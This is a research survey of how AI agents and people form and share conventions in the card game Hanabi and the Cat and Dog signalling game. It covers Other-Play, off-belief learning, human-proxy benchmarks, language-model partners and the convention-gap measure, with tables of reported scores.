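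Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, guide only one member of the team. That agent receives the usual reward for the team's score plus a penalty for breaking a chosen convention, while its teammates receive only the usual reward. Liu and colleagues tested two conventions:

- **5 Save.** If a teammate holds a 5 that nobody has hinted at, the agent loses a point of reward for giving any hint that names neither rank 5 nor the colour of such a 5.
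- **The Chop.** The agent loses two points for discarding anything except its newest unhinted card, and one point for discarding when all its cards have received hints.

Human players use the same names, but their rules differ. The H-Group, for example, defines the chop as the oldest unhinted card, and its members save 5s only with rank hints.

An extra network module receives the agent's observations and its latest convention penalty, and helps steer its choices. In tests of the 5 Save convention, the guided agent followed the convention consistently, and its team generally scored higher than teams trained without guidance. With the penalty alone, the agent still followed the convention, but its team scored lower. When every agent was guided instead of just one, game scores were similar, but the agents followed the convention less closely. The benefit was less clear for some of the learning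 algorithms, and teams without guidance often did about as well if their agents shared one network.

The experiment shows that guiding one agent can be enough to make its behaviour predictable and help the team. Liu and colleagues also suggest that teams that didn't follow 5 Save were probably stuck with inferior conventions. Their measure can't establish this, because it also penalises good alternatives. For example, a Bayesian Action Decoder agent that protected a white 5 with a green hint would lose a point each time, even though its partner understood the message.

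### Learned scores then and now

In 2019, *A Cooperative Benchmark*, which announced the Hanabi research software, called discovering conventions an unsolved problem because agents needed so much training data to score well. The agent ACHA had trained on about 20 billion moves and still did badly in large teams. The table shows how much learned agents have improved since then, with WTFWThat's hand-written arithmetic code for comparison.

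| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA (2019) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Hu and Foerster's best agents (2020) | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Ataraxos without search | 24.45 | 24.61 | 24.47 | 23.49 |
| Ataraxos with every player searching | 24.65 | 24.86 | 24.85 | 24.41 |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |

Sokota and colleagues trained each of Ataraxos's Hanabi policies on a single graphics processor in two days. They start with large changes to the policy and a strong incentive to vary its moves, then gradually reduce both, so the agents can explore early and play more consistently later. With search, Ataraxos gets a perfect score in 77.5% of two-player games and 89.9% of three-player games.

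The results that Sokota and colleagues report can be state of the art only among learned agents. With five players, WTFWThat without search still averages almost half a point more than Ataraxos, and 91.5% of its games are perfect, compared with 58.1% for Ataraxos. With search added, WTFWThat also does better with four players.

It is unclear why learned agents haven't matched the arithmetic code in large teams. Hu and Foerster, whose agents had the same weakness, suggested that their method didn't deliberately explore different conventions. An arithmetic code may also be unusually hard to reach through small improvements, because the team gains nothing until the sender announces a sum and the receivers subtract the right numbers from it.

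### Is joint training a prior agreement?

Agents trained together start each game with shared conventions that they never had to negotiate. Foerster and colleagues assume that agents train together and then act separately, so every agent knows the others' policies. An agent that receives a hint can therefore work out which hands would have led to it. Human players have to discuss their conventions, read the same guide or play together for a long time before they can do this.

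Players using the Bayesian Action Decoder must also share their method of calculating beliefs and their random seeds. The seeds matter most during training. They had little effect in the final tests, where the agents almost always chose the move that the network rated highest.

The learned codes also fit most of Lewis's account of convention. The agents benefit from following the same code, they could have done equally well with another, and neither would do better by changing it alone. Common knowledge is harder to attribute to them. A network can respond correctly to a red hint without representing what its partner knows, or that yellow and green could have been used instead. The public belief is closer to common knowledge, since both players calculate it from the same information in the same way, but the programmers built in that shared calculation.

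A human team can usually explain its conventions to a new member, but learned conventions exist only in the network's weights, so observers have to reconstruct them from games. Wu could see the agents' beliefs after each move but still couldn't work out exactly when they played their cards from newest to oldest and when they reversed the order.

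## What happens when partners do not share a convention

A player who interprets a hint using the wrong convention acts on it as confidently as if the interpretation were right. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents from separate training runs that misunderstood each other in this way. One agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

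### High scores that depend on the partner

Bard and colleagues measured how often such codes clash by having agents from different training runs play together. They trained ACHA from 50 random starts for two-player games and 30 for four-player games, and kept the ten best agents for each team size. They added only one Rainbow agent because separate Rainbow runs had learned nearly the same strategy. Every pairing played 1,000 games under strict scoring.

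In two-player games with copies of themselves, the agents averaged 20 points or more. With other partners, their scores fell sharply, and some agents scored essentially zero with every other partner. Under strict scoring, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, so an average near zero means that the team lost all three in almost every game. The pattern was the same in four-player tests, in which one agent joined three copies of another.

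Hand-written programs can be just as fragile. SmartBot assumes that all players follow the same rules it does, and with other partners it can conclude that a card in its hand matches no card in the deck. In early trials with ACHA, SmartBot crashed in every game because ACHA made moves that those rules exclude. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the team then scored zero.

Bard and colleagues recommend letting an agent study ten games between its future teammates before it joins them. Neither ACHA nor Rainbow could use such examples. The results therefore show how poorly the agents' conventions matched, but not how quickly a more adaptable agent could learn a partner's conventions.

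### When a free signal is worth sending

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, use a small game to isolate the problem, and later work calls it Cat and Dog. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A barrier hides it from Bob, who has to guess which it is. Alice moves first and has three kinds of move:

- **Quit.** The game ends and the team gets 1 point.
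- **Reveal.** Alice removes the barrier, which costs the team 5 points, and Bob sees the pet.
- **Signal.** Alice turns on a light that Bob can see, or leaves it off. Either costs nothing.

If Alice hasn't quit, Bob can guess or quit. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and quitting earns 0.5.

If Alice reveals the pet, Bob guesses correctly and the team gets 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the two have agreed that "on" means cat, the light earns them the full 10. Without an agreement, Alice has to estimate the chance q that Bob will read the light as she intends. If he always guesses, signalling earns an average of

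10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. Compared with revealing the pet, a correct reading gains 5 points and a misreading loses 15, so Alice needs better than three-to-one odds of a correct reading.

| Chance that Bob reads the light correctly | Average from signalling | Average from revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 75% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 |

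"On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so with a complete stranger q is 0.5. Bob can avoid a loss by quitting, which is his best choice unless he is more than 52.5% sure of the pet. If he quits, the team gets half a point, still far less than 5.

Even when a convention is widespread, two partners may not share it. Suppose everyone in a group always signals, but a share f of them use one code and the rest use the opposite. Two people chosen at random share a code with probability f² + (1 − f)². This exceeds 0.75 only if more than about 85% of the group use the same code.

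Hu and colleagues trained ten agents on this game by self-play. All of them learned to use the light, but some learned one code and some the other. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, about half of the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

Hanabi players can fully identify a card with two hints or give a single hint with an agreed meaning. The single hint saves a token, but a partner who doesn't know the agreement may misread the hint and lose a life.

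### Other-Play and interchangeable labels

One remedy is to stop agents from learning codes that a stranger could only guess. Other-Play, the method in the 2020 paper, does this for codes that depend on interchangeable labels. Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

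Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point. Strangers who each choose one of the nine at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. But both can tell from the payoffs that the tenth lever is different, and if they both choose it, they earn 0.9 points every time.

In Hanabi, the five colours are like the nine equal levers. There are 120 ways to rename them, and none of them changes the game. During training, Other-Play gives each agent its own random renaming, so one agent's red hint may reach its partner as a blue hint. The agent learns the policy π that maximises

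the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all renamings φ,

where J is the team's expected score and φ(π) is the same policy with the colours renamed.

In the Bayesian Action Decoder's convention, a red or yellow hint means "play your newest card". If the colours were randomly renamed, a partner would see such a hint as some other colour 60% of the time and the convention would fail, so training would no longer favour it. Rank hints can still carry a conventional meaning because ranks are not interchangeable: a stack has to start with a 1 and end with a 5.

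Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder. They also tested a version with an extra task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or neither. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs, and ran 10,000 two-player games for every pairing.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
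| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play average by almost 13 points and barely lowered the self-play score, presumably because the agents could replace their colour codes with others that worked about as well. The prediction task raised the cross-play average even more, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the task encouraging agents to rely on literal content and confident predictions.

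Twenty people recruited from a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then played with the agents. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an agent from ordinary self-play, under lenient scoring and without being told how either agent worked.

| Partner | Average score | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play agent | 15.75 | 45% |
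| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 85% |

On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in three. Strict scoring would have lowered the two averages to at most 13.75 and 3.75, because only 55% and 15% of the games, respectively, could have scored above zero.

The self-play agent played well with agents that differed from it only in their random start, averaging 20.99 points, but people could barely play with it. Scoring well with agents trained by the same method is therefore weak evidence that people will understand an agent.

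Other-Play also fails to remove some arbitrary codes. One agent learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours only turns one colour hint into another, so it doesn't change this code, although no newcomer would guess it. Larger networks were more likely to learn incompatible strategies of this kind.

The method also requires a programmer to specify which labels are interchangeable. That is easy for Hanabi's colours, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) notes that finding such symmetries is computationally hard in general. The paper instead proposes k-level reasoning, in which each agent learns the best response to an agent one level below it, and the lowest-level agent moves at random. Hu and colleagues had tried this kind of hierarchy in 2020 but did not get good cross-play scores.

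### Off-belief learning, one level at a time

The Cat and Dog game shows a weakness of learning to respond to a random partner. If Alice expects Bob to act at random, she has no reason to give up points to reveal the pet, because he would ignore what he saw. Her best move is to quit for 1 point. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained with a similar hierarchy quit at the first level. At higher levels they adopted arbitrary codes using the light, and never learned to reveal the pet for a safe 5 points.

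Off-belief learning avoids this by treating the past and the future differently. At level 1, an agent interprets every earlier move as if a player had chosen it at random, so it takes only the literal content from a hint. But it expects everyone to play well from now on, and values each possible move as follows:

value of a move = average final score if everyone plays at level 1 from here on,

with the average taken over all the hidden cards that the literal information allows, weighted by their probabilities.

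In Cat and Dog, a level 1 Bob learns nothing from the light. He expects a guess to earn 0 on average, so he quits for 0.5. Alice can predict this. She expects 0.5 from signalling, 1 from quitting and 5 from revealing the pet, so she reveals it. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained in this way scored 5 when paired with themselves and with each other.

A level 2 agent interprets earlier moves as if a level 1 agent had made them. Level 1 agents give hints that their partners can use, so a level 2 agent can infer that a hint probably concerns a useful card. If a teammate passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent can infer that the teammate saw a reason not to make it. Each higher level likewise interprets moves as coming from the level below.

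Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution for a given starting policy and a given small amount of randomness in the agents' choices. The agents' interpretation of past moves is fixed before they start learning a new level, so a chance habit can't grow into a convention as it can in ordinary self-play.

To train a level in Hanabi, the researchers first train a separate network to estimate the hidden cards from the moves of the level below. For each move, the program draws a possible hand from this network's estimates and simulates what happens next. The agent learns from the simulated result instead of the real one.

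The table shows average scores in two-player games under strict scoring. Hu and colleagues trained five agents with each method and played 5,000 games per pairing. They also built three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot, one of the Other-Play agents, mainly uses rank hints to mark playable cards. Color Bot earned extra reward for colour hints early in its training. Clone Bot learned to imitate human games from an online board-game site.

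| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
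| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

At level 1, self-play and cross-play scores are almost the same, as one would expect if separate runs had learned the same policy. These agents average nearly 21 points without any conventions. They know both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they play. They know only the rank of about another 28%, but Hu and colleagues found that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

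By level 4, the agents score as well in self-play as Other-Play agents do, and two points higher in cross-play, where separately trained agents of the same kind play together. The cross-play gap is larger with three players, where the level 4 agents score 23.02 and Other-Play agents score 17.36. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is weak evidence of how well it plays with strangers, because Rank Bot was produced by the same method.

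Agents at the higher levels also develop their own style of play. From level 2 to level 4, their average score with Color Bot rises by three points, while their average with Rank Bot falls by one and a half. Because their training has only one solution, agents trained the same way can predict each other, but they are still more compatible with some partners than with others.

A level 1 agent learns nothing from its partner's reasons for acting. In Cat and Dog, it therefore earns only half of the 10 points that an agreed code would earn. In Hanabi, the higher levels recover much of this kind of information, but they still can't adopt a new convention during a game. Off-belief learning also doesn't capture two habits that Hu and colleagues point out in human players. People often adapt to each other as they play, and they discard in ways that partners can easily predict.

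Both remedies also depend on some prior agreement. The paper on Other-Play is about which learning method independent designers should agree on if they can't agree on how to play each game. Two agents trained with off-belief learning understand each other because they start from the same random policy and train through the same levels. They don't need to agree on conventions beforehand, but their designers have to choose the same method.

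### Imitation humans as test partners

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore built programs that stand in for human players. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live, all played with H-Group conventions. Players who follow these conventions can still differ in style, because they know different parts of the system and combine them in different ways.

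The researchers built two of these human proxies for each team size. They first trained a network to predict the move a person made in each position. These imitators play well in familiar positions but can fail badly after an unusual move. When three copies of an imitator played together, they lost all their lives in about 71% of games.

The researchers then improved the imitators through self-play, penalizing them for departing from the choices they had learned from people. The share of three-player games lost in this way fell to 0.27%. The finished proxies averaged about 22.8 points with two players and 21.0 with three.

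This extra training could have replaced the human conventions with new ones, so Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies still played like people. In two-player games the networks had not seen, the proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, a few percentage points below the original imitators. The human move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. When a hint token was available, people gave a hint on 47% of turns, and the two proxies on 45% and 48%.

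Anyone who enters the challenge can train on 3,079 published games. The proxies stay on the researchers' server, and entrants have to register their experiment before they get a single run of 1,000 games. This makes it hard to tune an agent to these particular partners. The first results, under strict scoring, were:

| Agent | Average with two players (median) | Average with three players (median) |
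|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Training with a varied population | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
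| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Imitation only | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

The level 4 off-belief agent came within two points of the proxies' own average and beat every method that learned from the published games, although it had never seen a human game. The best of those methods, an agent trained as a partner for an imitator, averaged 19.41. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with an imitator based on the full collection of games, the average rose to 22.59. A large record of a partner's habits therefore works about as well as sharing their conventions, but the published set of fewer than 2,000 two-player games was too small.

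Other-Play had a median score of 19 with two players but an average of only 13.91, which suggests that many games went well while others ended in a score of zero. The population-trained agent trained with 144 versions of other self-play agents, taken from 36 training runs at four stages each, but this did not prepare it well for human conventions.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, lost all its lives in at least half of its two-player games. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions to its instructions nearly doubled its average score. In three-player games the description made little difference, and the model did better than every other agent in the test. These figures come from 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

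The challenge measures how well agents play with proxies that imitate people who use one family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing with human partners. A high score also doesn't show that an agent would play well with a Board Game Arena player, who may interpret a colour hint on the oldest card differently.

### Language models as Hanabi partners

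Language models share some background, because their training text included material about Hanabi and they can reason about a partner in words. Ramesh and colleagues studied 17 models and ran a small cross-play test with two of them. They put one copy of xAI's Grok-3-mini in teams of two to five players, with OpenAI's o4-mini filling the other seats. The models had to keep their own notes on what each player knew, without help from the game software.

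Teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3 points, teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9, and mixed teams scored between the two. In five-player games, Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns but raised the average by about 1.7 points. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with agents trained specifically for Hanabi, whose scores drop sharply when they play with unfamiliar partners.

One likely reason is that these models depended less on a private code. Agents that average 24 points through secret colour signals need a partner who knows those signals, while a model that averages 11 to 15 probably relies more on the literal content of hints and on obvious intentions. The lenient scoring also hides some failures. The test covered only two models, so the result may not hold for others.

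A model's policy can also change with its prompt. With a minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of hint tokens, but it discarded more often with a longer prompt that included strategy advice and a list of possible cards. Two copies of the same model could therefore misinterpret each other if they had different prompts.

### Two models, two "natural" signals

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports tests of newer models on Cat and Dog. The researchers explained the rules, told the models they would play with independent partners, and asked them to aim for a high score with those partners. Revealing the pet for 5 points was still the safe choice.

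In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that neither light code was inherently better, but reasoned that turning the light on would usually mean the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean dog, which it called the natural convention. The team lost 10 points. Quitting would have been the better choice for a Bob who doubted the code, but GPT-5.2 didn't consider it.

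Alphabetical order caused similar clashes when the researchers asked models to write a complete policy as a computer program. Many programs paired "cat" with "on" because they put both first in an ordering. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and paired "cat" with "off". The order of the animals also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Five models wrote these programs. A program averaged 9.75 points when paired with itself, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with a program by a different model. So even two programs by the same model often used opposite codes.

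Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 had revealed the pet in about 75% of trials, but did so in only about 5% after being told that its partner was a copy. In the rest, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal.

Greater general ability didn't reliably help either. Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B nearly always revealed the pet, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of the animal. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, revealed the pet in 6% to 11% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from never revealing it to revealing it in 74% of trials when the researchers let it reason more. More reasoning tended to lower the scores of two smaller models, because they more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist.

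### Shared principles in place of a shared code

The researchers then gave every model the same short set of written principles. The principles required the model to reject any move that relied on a signalling convention if a different convention would work equally well. They also ruled out divisions of roles that the players could swap. They contained no code for the light and didn't mention Cat and Dog.

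Four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) played each other and themselves in both seats, for 16 pairings of five games each. Without the principles, pairings averaged between −1 and 7 points, with an overall average of 3.3. With them, every pairing scored exactly 5. Replacing the principles with examples of good coordination from other games raised the overall average only to 4.3, and some pairings still lost points.

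The principles work like the first level of off-belief learning because they lead both players to the option that needs no interpretation. They have a similar drawback. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can reveal the answer early, establish a code and use it for the rest of the game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged about 83 points out of 100 without the principles, but with them they revealed the answer in every round and scored 50.

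The principles can also rule out an arbitrary code that strangers would have found on their own. In the altered version of Foerster and colleagues' small card game, two opposite codes each earn 10 points and a safe option earns 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 points together because most matched A with card 1 and C with card 2. The principles discouraged this matching, and the average fell to 7.10, below the safe option's 8. Labels can help strangers coordinate when both find the same match obvious, but Other-Play is designed to ignore this kind of clue.

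The principles did not raise the models' scores in Hanabi itself, which the researchers tested in a reduced form with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. A shorter set of principles, which a program had developed by testing many versions on other games, did not raise scores either. It advised models to prefer moves that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations.

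Most failures in the reduced game came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. In a common one, the receiver wrongly assumed that the sender was following the H-Group's principle of only giving hints about cards that the team will eventually play. Cat and Dog has a safe move that removes all doubt for a fixed penalty, but a Hanabi player with three tokens can't fully identify many cards, so partners still have to decide how much to infer from each hint.

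## How much of the information conventions carry

Reading more into a hint than it states helps only if the sender's choice of hint carries extra information. Foerster and colleagues estimated that conventions accounted for roughly 40% of the information for the Bayesian Action Decoder, the agent that hints red or yellow to get its partner to play their newest card. Later studies addressed related questions about people and other agents, mostly by counting how often risky plays succeed.

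### Scoring a belief against the real cards

Foerster and colleagues compared what the players could believe about each hidden card with the real card, and scored the beliefs by cross-entropy. A belief that gives the true card a probability q scores log₂(1/q) bits, and the cross-entropy is the average score over many cards. Lower scores are better. A belief that is certain of the true card scores 0, and one that gives it one chance in eight scores 3 bits. Confidence in the wrong card raises the score sharply, so a belief that gives the true card one chance in a thousand scores almost 10 bits. If the probabilities are accurate, the cross-entropy equals the uncertainty that remains.

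They scored three versions of the public belief in the decoder's games:

- **Hints and card counts.** For each card, this belief keeps every identity that the hints allow, and weights it by the number of copies that are not yet in the stacks or the discard pile.
- **The same, made self-consistent.** This version also allows for copies that are probably in other positions, so that two cards can't both seem likely to be the only white 5.
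- **The same, with inference from moves.** This version also weights each identity by how likely it makes the moves that the players chose.

Self-consistency lowered the cross-entropy somewhat, and inference from moves lowered it much more.

### Two meanings of "40%"

Foerster and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that beliefs including inference from moves have about 40% less uncertainty than beliefs based on the literal content of hints. In their results section, they write that about 40% of the information comes from conventions. These descriptions of the result refer to different quantities, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows.

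| What the player uses | Uncertainty left about a card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 bits |
| Literal content | 2.0 bits |
| Literal content and conventions | 1.2 bits |

Conventions reduce the player's remaining uncertainty from 2.0 bits to 1.2, a cut of 40%. They supply 0.8 of the 1.8 bits the player has gained in all, or 44%.

The share also depends on how much uncertainty a player with no information is assumed to start with. If that were the 4.57 bits of an unknown card in a full deck, the same 0.8 bits would be only 24% of the total gain. The reduction in uncertainty does not depend on this starting point, so it is the safer reading of the 40%.

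The estimate describes one agent in two-player games. It treats the cards as independent, which can distort the amounts. If a player knows that two cards are the red 1 and the blue 4 but not which is which, one bit would identify both, but scoring each card separately counts one bit of uncertainty for each, or two in total. The estimate also uses public beliefs, which leave out what a player learns by looking at the partner's hand.

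Bits also don't measure usefulness. For example, learning that a card is red lowers the cross-entropy even if the player holding it has no immediate use for the information.

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison for another two-player agent, which averages 24.08 points. Over 1,000 games, the researchers tested three ways of predicting a player's own hand: using only hints and card counts, using a neural network that had learned which hands go with which histories of play, and checking every possible hand against the partner's moves. The network did considerably better than hints and counts, and the exact check did better still, especially late in the game. The paper gives no percentage, so its result supports the direction of the decoder's estimate but not its size.

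Players can rely on this extra information only as long as their partner behaves as expected. When one player used the network's predictions to search for better moves, the average score rose from 24.08 to 24.48. When both players did so, it rose only to 24.34, because each made moves that the other's predictions did not account for.

### What players know about the cards they play

The nearest available figure for human players covers only the cards they play. Dizdarević and colleagues calculated how much of a card's colour and rank its owner knew when playing it, counting knowledge of exactly one of the two properties as 50%. The average was 44% over 101,096 two-player games and 42% with three players.

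Agents that use no conventions know far more about the cards they play. The level 1 off-belief agents of Hu and colleagues know both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they play, and only the rank of about another 28%, so they would score at least 74% on roughly the same measure. At higher levels, the agents play fewer cards that they fully know. By the last level, they play cards known only by colour about as often as cards known only by rank, much as people do.

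These percentages don't measure how much risk a player takes. At the start of the game, a player can safely play a card they know only to be a 1, but not one they know only to be red.

### Predicted and actual failures

In September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues introduced a measure of this risk, the convention gap. For every play, their program lists all the hands that the player could hold, given the hints and the cards in view. It weights each hand by the number of ways in which the unseen cards could produce it, and then calculates:

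failure probability = weight of the hands in which the played card is unplayable ÷ weight of all the possible hands

In their example of a card that is red or blue, three of the eight remaining possibilities are playable, so the probability that playing the card fails is 5/8. The calculation is exact, but it doesn't account for why the partner gave each hint.

The convention gap is the average of these probabilities over many plays, minus the share of plays that failed. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) gives an example of five plays with failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, which average 40%. If one of the five fails, the actual failure rate is 20% and the gap is 20 percentage points.

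Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player knows only what the game has shown. Under these conditions, no method of choosing cards can beat the literal odds. If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap therefore shows that the partner's choices revealed more than their literal content.

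They checked the method on simulated partners whose choices revealed nothing extra. The gap was −0.01 percentage points over about 2.06 million plays. Partners who chose at random among the legal hints produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points. The ban on empty hints makes the number of legal hints depend on the hand, so even a random choice reveals a little about it.

### People with people, and people with programs

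The human games came from Hanab Live, where many players learn the H-Group's conventions. After removing unfinished games and those with suspected bots, Fukushima and colleagues had 425 two-player games, with 9,017 plays by 155 players. They also used the released records of 2,040 games between a person and a program from the experiment by Eger and colleagues. Finally, they simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based programs.

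| Who made the plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with programs | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Programs with programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The programs' gap was close to zero mainly because they took few risks. About 82% of their plays had no chance of failing, and such plays have a gap of zero whatever the partner's hints might have revealed.

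People with human partners used more information than the hints literally stated. For each turn, Fukushima and colleagues compared the card the player chose with the card in the same hand that was safest by literal content. The literally safest cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the chosen cards, even though the chosen cards had a higher predicted failure rate based on literal content (31.4% against 27.1%).

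How recently a card had received a hint helped predict which card a player would choose. But always playing the most recently hinted card would have failed 26.7% of the time, so the players were following something more complicated.

In human pairs, 5% of plays were of cards that no hint had touched. These plays were predicted to fail 68.5% of the time but failed only 22.3% of the time. When people played with programs, their plays of untouched cards failed 84.3% of the time, more than the predicted 72.2%. A likely reason is that these programs often point out playable cards, so a card they have passed over is less likely to be playable than the counts suggest.

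The three programs in the experiment by Eger and colleagues also affected their human partners very differently. The baseline gives hints for their literal content, while the other two choose hints to prompt a particular action from the partner.

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Touched cards that were playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 57.4% |
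| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 59.3% |
| Baseline | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 43.5% |

Judged only by what the hints literally stated, people took similar risks with all three partner programs, but their plays failed about twice as often with the baseline. This happened even though the baseline's hints contained slightly more literal information, ruling out on average 39.0% of the remaining possibilities across the hand, compared with 36.5% and 36.2% for the other two programs. When a person played a card directly after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time if the hint came from the baseline and about 8% if it came from either of the others.

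Two participants made 53% of the human plays in this experiment. Counting every participant equally reduces the overall gap from 16.4 to 14.6 percentage points. The difference between partners also appears within individuals, as participants who played with more than one program had a gap 16 to 20 percentage points larger with either intention-based program than with the baseline.

### Off-belief agents on the same scale

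The off-belief agents are a useful comparison because they start by reading moves literally and infer more at each higher level. Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 games at each of five levels, pairing each agent with a copy of itself.

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
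| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

From level 1 to level 5, the literal risk of the agents' plays triples while their actual failure rate falls by more than half. Even at level 1, there is a small gap between the literal risk and the failure rate. Level 1 agents take hints literally, but they probably hint more often at playable cards, so a hinted card is slightly more likely to be playable than the hint's literal content implies.

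People with human partners have a larger gap than any of the five levels, but a larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 averages 24.2 points, while the human games averaged 18.5 under strict scoring. In the experiment by Eger and colleagues, the full agent's plays had a gap of 16.9 percentage points and failed 15.4% of the time. The other two programs played almost only cards certain to be playable, so they had a gap of zero and almost never failed.

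The extra inference can also lower the score. Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels. When a level 5 agent played a card directly after a colour hint about it, the play failed 0.8% of the time if the partner was a copy of itself and 13.3% of the time if the partner was a level 1 agent. These mixed pairs averaged 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level 1 agents averaged.

### Where in the game players use conventions

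Fukushima and Puphal sorted the same human plays, and those of the off-belief agents, into situations according to what had happened to the card before it was played. Each situation's contribution to the total is its share of plays multiplied by its gap.

| Situation of the played card | Share of human plays | Human gap | Part of human total | Share of level 5 plays | Level 5 gap | Part of level 5 total |
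|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint just before | 29.0% | +40.9 | 45% | 40.4% | +40.3 | 75% |
| Rank hint just before | 24.5% | +20.1 | 19% | 24.3% | +11.9 | 13% |
| Hint earlier | 41.1% | +16.8 | 26% | 33.7% | +6.4 | 10% |
| No hint, newest card | 2.9% | +48.8 | 5% | 0.8% | +23.5 | 1% |
| No hint, older card | 2.5% | +43.2 | 4% | 0.7% | +18.3 | 1% |

Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from the habit of playing a card as soon as the partner names its colour. A colour hint does not reveal rank, and based on the hints' literal content, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time. The agents evidently treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. People do the same with equal success, but rely on a wider range of situations.

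The sign can also stay valid after a delay. When level 5 agents knew only a card's colour and made at least one other move before playing it, their gap was about 62 percentage points, the highest of any category. The gap can't show whether the information came from the original hint or from the partner giving no warning in the meantime.

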